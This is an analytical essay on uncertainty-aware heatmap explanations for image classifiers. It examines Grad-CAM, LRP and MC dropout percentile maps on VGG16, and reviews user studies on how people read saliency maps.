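| Castles without lampposts | Castle: mean ± standard deviation | Castle: 5th percentile | Lamppost: mean ± standard deviation | Lamppost: 5th percentile |
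|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | −0.66 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | −0.66 |
| 1 | 0.75 ± 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.50 | −0.57 |
| 9 | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.05 ± 0.22 | −0.32 |
| 49 | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.01 ± 0.10 | −0.15 |

After nine such pictures, the intersection map shows the castle in red and the lamppost in blue, as in the 2020 example. If the targets averaged 0.6 instead, the lamppost's weight would settle near 0.4. After 49 pictures, the 5th percentile of that weight would be 0.24, so the lamppost would stay red, and the model would really use it.

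The prior matters in any direction where the data don't constrain the weights. Izmailov and colleagues propose priors that allow little variation in such directions, which makes the networks more robust. If the prior variance of $d$ were 0.08 instead of 2, both weights would have a 5th percentile of 0.27 even without any pictures of castles alone. The lamppost would then turn red, although the data would contain no more information about it than before.

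### Errors that repeat in every sample

Percentiles can remove an error only if it varies between samples. Grad-CAM makes one that does not, because it gives each feature map one weight for all positions. If two cells $u$ and $v$ have the same activations in every feature map, they get the same relevance whatever the weights are:

$$L_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_u\Big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_v\Big) = L_v$$

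If the activations at the two cells match in every sampled network, their heatmap values have the same average, standard deviation and percentiles, even if the later layers don't use one of the cells.

In the two-cell network, an edge detector responds equally to a tower and a lamppost, with an activation of 2 in each cell. Suppose five posterior samples give the tower cell weights of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while the lamppost cell's weight is always zero. Grad-CAM averages the two weights in each sample, so both cells get relevances from 0.8 to 1.2. Even the lowest relevance is clearly positive, so the lamppost stays red although it never affects the score. HiResCAM would give the lamppost cell a relevance of zero in every sample.

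Two places in a real photograph rarely have exactly the same activations, but similar activations are enough to produce similar credit. Training an ensemble from scratch would not solve the problem either, because a convolutional network responds the same way to two identical patches away from the picture's edges, whatever its weights.

A constant error increases the mean relevance without increasing the standard deviation, so it makes false credit look more certain. Bykov and colleagues (2025) write that their maps help to distinguish "random artifacts" from systematic behaviour learned by the model. The maps cannot do this for systematic artefacts of the explanation method, which look just like systematic behaviour of the network.

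### What dropout varies in VGG16

For the castle photograph, even the network varied only in part. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG networks, describes dropout only on the first two fully connected layers, at a rate of 0.5. PyTorch's widely used implementation, *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*, has the same layout, so VGG16's 13 convolutional layers have no dropout.

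Bykov and colleagues used a pretrained VGG16 for the castle photograph and did not retrain it. They do not mention adding dropout layers to it, whereas the 2025 study describes adding some to the convolutional part of the lung-tissue network. So the castle photograph's convolutional features were almost certainly identical in all 100 samples.

This limits how far the heatmaps can differ. The convolutional part of VGG16 passes 25,088 numbers to the fully connected layers. Let $r_m$ be the relevance that those layers assign to these numbers in sample $m$. LRP then divides it among the pixels in proportions that depend only on the weights and activations of the convolutional layers, which are the same every time. Each heatmap is therefore

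$$R_m = M r_m$$

with the same matrix $M$ for all 100 samples. Whatever turned the lamppost from red to blue must have happened in the fully connected layers. If the convolutional layers place relevance on sharp outlines regardless of the class, as the results of Sixt and colleagues suggest they might, they do so in every sample. The samples also exclude any network that detects lampposts differently from this one.

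What does the spread from dropout measure, then? Suppose, for simplicity, that there is one dropout layer followed by a linear output. Let $a_i$ be the amount that the lamppost contributes to the castle score through unit $i$. Dropout at rate $p$ switches off each unit with probability $p$ and scales up the others to compensate. The lamppost's relevance then has

$$\mu = \sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i a_i^2}$$

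At $p = 0.5$, the fraction under the root is 1. The lamppost's figures in the first table could then come from 55 units that each add 0.02 to the score and 45 that each subtract 0.02. The castle's could come from 70 units that each add 0.02 and 30 that each subtract it, and the watermark's from 36 units that each add about 0.017, with none subtracting.

In this model, the lamppost looks uncertain because the units that count it for and against "castle" nearly cancel out, which is a real property of the network. But once the trained weights are fixed, the formula for this uncertainty depends on the dropout rate and not on the amount of training data, whereas a true posterior narrows as data accumulate. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the lamppost's standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.07 and its 5th percentile rises to 0.09, so it would turn red even with the same photograph and trained weights.

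### Do the samples come from a posterior?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) make a similar criticism in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, pointing out that MC dropout produces a distribution with many separate peaks even if the true posterior has only one. Switching off some of the weights determines where the peaks lie, so their positions reflect the method's design rather than the data. Users also choose the dropout rate, often by looking for the best accuracy.

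They tested this on a regression problem with ten weights, small enough to calculate the exact posterior. Dropout allowed 1,024 combinations of weights, none of which was the true function, so it gave the true function a probability of zero. The bell-shaped approximations they tried all gave it some probability. An ensemble of 100 networks is also a finite list that will almost never contain the exact true function, so this objection to dropout is weaker than it sounds. The arbitrary positions of the peaks are a more serious problem for interpreting the spread.

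In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) examined where uncertainty grows by training networks to reproduce a known curve from 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became much less certain in the gap, while the spread from MC dropout stayed about the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional test, the MC dropout spread also failed to widen inside a hole in the data, although the predictions there were badly wrong.

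In the co-occurrence example, castles without lampposts are a gap of this kind. A proper posterior would be wide there, but the one from MC dropout might not be. Djupskås and colleagues got a more realistic result by combining dropout networks trained from different starting weights, which requires retraining. They tested only small regression problems, and they write that more work is needed before fully rejecting MC dropout.

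*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) judges MC dropout more mildly, calling it an important baseline and accepting it as a simple Bayesian approximation. But it criticizes the fixed dropout pattern for imposing a "rigid uncertainty structure" that recalibrating the results afterwards cannot remove.

Switching to another approximation may not help. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested several popular methods on artificial regression problems and real image classification. One was the Laplace approximation, which Bykov and colleagues used for the digits on random photographs. A true Bayesian model reaches the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. The tested methods did not update consistently, and they lost information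 from old data when new data arrived.

Forgetting would matter in the co-occurrence example. Suppose a model first learns from pictures with both objects that the weights add up to 1, then learns from 49 pictures of castles alone that the castle's weight is close to 1. In a Bayesian model, these two facts together give the lamppost a weight of 0.01 ± 0.10. A model that had completely forgotten the first batch would return to the prior, 0 ± 1, and its estimate would be very uncertain even though the data had already shown that the lamppost's weight was near zero. VGG16 was not learning from new batches when Bykov and colleagues explained it, so this failure bears on their heatmaps only indirectly. But it shows that the spread from a method called Bayesian may not mean what a posterior's spread would.

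*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) similarly concludes that a method meant to approximate a Bayesian model can still make predictions that contradict each other, and that the degree of contradiction has to be measured because the method's origin does not determine it. Good results on other tests cannot replace this measurement. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) notes that a method can do well on benchmarks without accurately approximating the average over the true posterior. The 2020 pixel-flipping results are therefore evidence that low percentiles find important pixels, but not that the 100 networks were a fair sample of the plausible ones.

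Some evidence suggests that sampled networks differ in meaningful ways. In *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022) gave a photograph of a farm to ten sampled networks, and only four classified it correctly. To see what the networks responded to, the researchers generated artificial pictures that strongly activated them. The pictures for the six networks that failed contained shapes like farm animals, which were missing from the photograph. When the researchers pasted in a tiny sheep from another picture, all ten networks recognised the farm.

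This edit suggests that some plausible networks need an animal to recognise a farm while others do not. The castle photograph lacks such a check. The edit is a single example, though, and pasting in an unrelated object of the same size would have been a useful control.

Grinwald and colleagues also found that the sampling method affects how much the networks differ. When they applied dropout throughout most of a ResNet-50, including its convolutional layers, the learned features varied more than with a method that combines ten separately trained networks and variants of each, even though dropout only produces variants of one network. A wide spread can therefore come from the sampling method as well as from a lack of data.

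### A stability check without a posterior

One reply is that the method doesn't need a true posterior. With MC dropout on VGG16, the 100 samples directly show whether an object still gets credit when a random half of the units in two layers are missing, even if the samples aren't Bayesian. Bykov and colleagues move towards this position in 2025, when they describe their aim as visualising variability under whichever approximation the user has chosen.

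I find this reply convincing, but it means a reader can conclude less from the map. A blue lamppost then means that its credit is fragile under one particular disturbance. The 5% is a share of dropout patterns, not a probability that the lamppost is irrelevant. The credit may still be accurate for the intact network, which classified the photograph. Stable credit can also be wrong, because the argument about repeated errors applies to any set of networks, including samples from an exact posterior.

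### Percentiles that do not add up

In a single network, LRP relevances get their meaning from adding up, at least approximately, to the class score. Taking the percentile separately at each pixel also destroys this property. Suppose the castle score is exactly 1 in every sample, and the castle and the lamppost have the means and standard deviations from the first table. Whenever the castle's relevance is higher, the lamppost's must be lower by the same amount. But the 5th-percentile map gives the castle 0.47 and the lamppost −0.13, for a total of 0.34, and the 95th-percentile map adds up to 1.66.

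A percentile map therefore can't show what share of the score the castle accounts for. The values in the average map, 0.8 and 0.2, still add up to the average score.

Computing the percentile for a whole object instead of for each pixel can even change the colour. Suppose the lamppost covers 100 pixels, each with a mean relevance of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the pixels vary independently. Every pixel has a 5th percentile of about −0.014, so the whole lamppost is blue. But the lamppost's total relevance has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, because much of the variation cancels out when the pixels are added together. The 5th percentile of the total is about 0.04, so the total is positive in over 95% of the samples.

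Neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, which reduces this cancellation. If all 100 pixels rose and fell together, the total would have a standard deviation of 1, and the lamppost would be blue by either calculation. For questions about objects, it is safer to outline the object, add up its relevance in each sample and then take the percentile. Somebody has to choose which object to outline, as they would for a removal test.

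### Grouping the sampled maps

Grouping the sampled heatmaps, as Bykov and colleagues do with SpRAy, avoids some of these problems because it keeps each network's map whole. They shrink the heatmaps, link each one to its nearest neighbours and group them by these links. They suggest that in tissue images real and spurious evidence might end up in different groups. A spurious pattern that dominated the map would then be less likely to make a pathologist overlook real signs of disease. They propose this as future work and have not tested it.

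Grouping the heatmaps could work only if different networks rely on different evidence. If a network uses both a horse and a watermark, both appear in its heatmap. In the 2025 watermark examples, the watermark had positive relevance in at least 95% of the samples, so it would appear in nearly every group. Grouping would separate the watermark from the horse only if their relative strength differed clearly between networks.

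In the co-occurrence example, the castle's weight can take any value around 0.5, and the lamppost's weight makes up the rest. The heatmaps therefore form a continuous range from mostly castle to mostly lamppost, with no gap between types. An algorithm set to find two groups would still split this range somewhere. The correlation between the two relevances, which is −1 here, would be more informative because it shows that the objects can substitute for each other in the training data.

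With MC dropout, groups can also arise from the sampling itself. If the only evidence for a class passes through one unit, dropout at a rate of 0.5 produces two kinds of heatmap, one with the evidence and one without, regardless of how much data the network was trained on. Bykov and colleagues found their seven groups for a picture of trousers in a small network whose dropout could switch off entire feature maps. Some of these groups may consist of samples in which the same feature map was off. Checking which maps were off in each group's samples would show whether this happened. Bykov and colleagues caution that the groups need not correspond to separate peaks of the posterior.

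Even when the groups are clearly separate, the grouping alone doesn't show which are real and which are spurious. But it could reduce the computation needed for removal tests, because one could start by running the edited castle photograph through a few networks from each group instead of all 100.

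## Studies of people who read heatmaps

Even an accurate heatmap helps only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. Someone who sees a lamppost highlighted in red could dismiss it as noise even though the classifier depends on it, or reject the classifier even though it ignores lampposts. Readers have sometimes noticed that a classifier relies on the background, but mostly when someone told them what to look for or they could study many of its mistakes.

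### Noticing that a classifier relies on the background

Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a tag even when a network ignores it. They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

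Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw concept scores, which measure how strongly a class responds to a feature that somebody has defined with example pictures, such as a tag. Others saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. These were the median ratings, with asterisks for the results that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant:

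| Shown to participants | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Spurious classifier, no warning | Spurious classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the spurious classifiers with any explanation method. With a warning, they did so only if they saw concept scores, which can be computed only for features that someone already suspects. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since participants who saw them gave the spurious classifiers a median rating of 3 and the normal ones a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical reader was undecided about a classifier that should not have been used.

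Readers did much better in an experiment that Colin, Fel and colleagues reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). The researchers recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In one task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps, and repeated this cycle twice. Half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing what a husky looks like did not help.

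The other tasks used two families of leaves and two species of fox. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round:

| Heatmap shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
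| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The map that ignores the classifier and highlights whatever is conspicuous in the picture did not help, so the benefit came from information about the classifier and not just from seeing an extra image.

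This is good evidence that people can learn from a highlighted background. But the background decided this classifier's answers, there were only two classes, and participants saw 15 examples, many of them errors. A reader of the castle heatmap sees only one photograph, which was classified correctly, and an object in it that may add only a little to the score.

None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both species, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Similarly, if a heatmap marks a lamppost in red, the network might be responding to the lamp, to any vertical edge or to the contrast with the wall.

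### Learning from LRP maps of VGG16

The study closest to the castle case is *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), which used LRP and a VGG16. In it, 64 people with a technical background predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph itself.

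Participants who saw heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, sometimes wrongly, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this proportion, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network. The heatmaps didn't make them more confident.

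The heatmaps did change which features participants thought the network used. With heatmaps, 84% of the features they listed were things a heatmap could mark on or near the animal, such as legs, outline or a saddle. Without heatmaps, the figure was 55%, and participants mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps might lead readers to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as brightness and contrast, which are hard to mark in one place.

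### Agreeing with wrong predictions

Many studies test whether a heatmap helps people judge if a prediction is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 participants. When people saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions for bird species, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet pictures, they accepted 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones.

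In a harder task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class without seeing the class names. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the bird classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. In the ImageNet version, showing the class names made people slightly less accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the names may have led participants to prefer maps that neatly covered the named object. Similarly, a reader who knows the class is "castle" may distrust red on a lamppost just because a lamppost isn't a castle.

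Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw a visual explanation. Some of the pictures contained small changes designed to mislead the classifier. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements:

| Added explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
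|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

A map of the most conspicuous object, made by a separate program that ignored the classifier, did about as well on ImageNet as the real heatmaps. Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. With dog breeds, people who saw its maps did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. In a small follow-up with experts, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, while the six who saw similar training pictures averaged 76.7%.

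These results are fairly typical. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies and found that heatmaps sometimes improved people's performance but often made no difference or did harm. They usually helped people understand the classifier only where its prediction was wrong, and usually helped people classify the picture themselves only where the prediction was right. The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect. The lamppost question is about understanding the classifier, and the castle prediction was correct, so these findings suggest a heatmap would be unlikely to help.

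### Showing people uncertainty

In recent studies, participants saw how certain an AI system was about its *prediction*. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people judged loan applications with advice from an AI system. The odds that they relied on the system were about 3.4 times as high when it displayed high confidence as when it displayed low confidence. Participants in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) also trusted the more certain of the models they compared. Trusting a more confident system is sensible if confident predictions are more often right, but it doesn't protect people from confident errors.

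In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts checked a classifier's labels for blood cells. Although they could see an uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of these wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. When the experts saw explanations of the uncertainty, some became more confident because the explanations matched their own doubts about the picture. With five people and nine questions, the study can show that such mistakes happen but not how common they are.

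*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty in words made no measurable difference to people's confidence in their own decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence was 5.78 both for people who read why the AI was uncertain and for people who read no explanation. When the AI's advice was wrong, the two averages were 5.76 and 5.70.

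Displaying uncertainty could increase trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) proposes this for geographic maps, on the grounds that a map that shows no uncertainty may look overconfident. If readers react to heatmaps the same way, a percentile display could make them trust a heatmap more without making it more accurate.

None of these studies showed people how a pixel's relevance varies between plausible networks, and no published study appears to have tested percentile heatmaps on readers. Bykov and colleagues considered such a test out of scope, although they write that combining low and high percentiles "will improve diagnostic speed" for pathologists. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) develops similar maps for electrical signals and evaluates them with numerical measures and visual inspection.

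### Two likely misreadings

The first likely misreading is that "certain" means "legitimate". Watermarks can stay red in the 5th-percentile map, and a reader who has learned that this map shows the most reliable evidence might conclude that the classifier is right to use them. The loan study makes this plausible, because people there treated displayed certainty as a reason to rely on the system. But that study concerned predictions, so the effect on heatmap readers is a guess.

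The way Bykov and colleagues present UAI+ could encourage this mistake. The caption of their ImageNet figure describes red as "high importance", although red in UAI+ marks agreement between samples rather than strength of relevance. Suppose one object has 10% of the maximum relevance in every sample, and another has 90% in half of the samples and none in the rest. UAI+ would show the first in red and the second in a middle colour, although the second has far more relevance on average. Dark blue in UAI+ means that few samples agree, but blue in the intersection map beside it means negative relevance.

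Readers are also likely to mistake a cleaner map for a more accurate one. A low percentile removes red from the surroundings, so the map looks tidier and closer to what people expect. Researchers have also favoured tidy maps. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) used low complexity, measured for example by the heatmap's compressed file size, as a secondary sign of quality. It also warns that a heatmap is not an outline of the object and that context may matter for the classification.

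Colin and colleagues found that simpler maps were more useful to readers in the husky and wolf task, though the results for leaves were inconclusive. However, the crowd workers' comparison of Grad-CAM with HiResCAM showed that ease of use is different from accuracy. For example, if a classifier depends on a lamppost, a map that omits the lamppost is easier to read but inaccurate.

Colour scaling can also confuse readers. The framework for electrical signals rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If someone did this with a picture containing only the castle, lamppost and watermark from the earlier example, the lamppost would have the same colour in both percentile maps, because it has the lowest value in each (−0.13 in one and 0.53 in the other). The reader could not see that its relevance had changed sign.

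### Useful maps and faithful maps

A heatmap is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier depends on. How well people perform a task with a heatmap is weak evidence that it is faithful. Nguyen and colleagues tested a map that highlighted the most conspicuous object in an image and contained no information about the classifier. People who used it judged ImageNet labels about as well as people who used Grad-CAM. Pointing to the object may be enough to help someone check a label.

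Predicting the classifier's answers is a better test, because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the classifier should not help people make those predictions. The husky and wolf results therefore show that the successful heatmaps contained information about the classifier. They don't show that the heatmaps assigned relevance correctly to each pixel, since a rough patch of red on the snow would have been enough to reveal the rule. When Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with the results of a pixel-deletion test, they found only a weak, possibly negative, relationship.

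Failure is equally hard to interpret. Readers may learn nothing from a faithful map because it is too complicated or because, as with the foxes, they can't tell what the highlighted areas have in common. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, a rating of 3 could mean that the heatmap didn't show the planted signal, or that participants saw the signal but didn't realise it was a problem.

Asking people whether a heatmap looks right doesn't test whether it shows what the classifier used. In *LLEXICORP* (2025), users agreed only 61% of the time that the highlighted areas showed where a feature was present. Among those who agreed and also recognised the feature, 89% found the explanation useful. Their approval depended on whether the map matched what they saw in the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students to rate gradient maps from three differently trained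 versions of a classifier. Such ratings can show which maps people trust, but a map could look cleaner because the network behaves more simply, not because the map is more faithful to it.

Regions that people mark as evidence do not reliably show what a classifier uses. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting human-marked regions affected a classifier much more than deleting random regions of the same size. But some masks that matched the human markings less well had larger effects.

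A useful study of percentile heatmaps would start with removal tests to measure how much each object matters to the classifier. Each reader would then see standard heatmaps, percentile heatmaps or maps that ignore the classifier, and predict how far the score falls when a given object is removed. The pictures should include a watermark the classifier consistently uses, an object whose real contribution varies between sampled networks, and an object that the standard heatmap wrongly credits. The study could then test whether percentile maps help readers dismiss the false credit, and whether they also lead readers to overlook the real but variable contribution.
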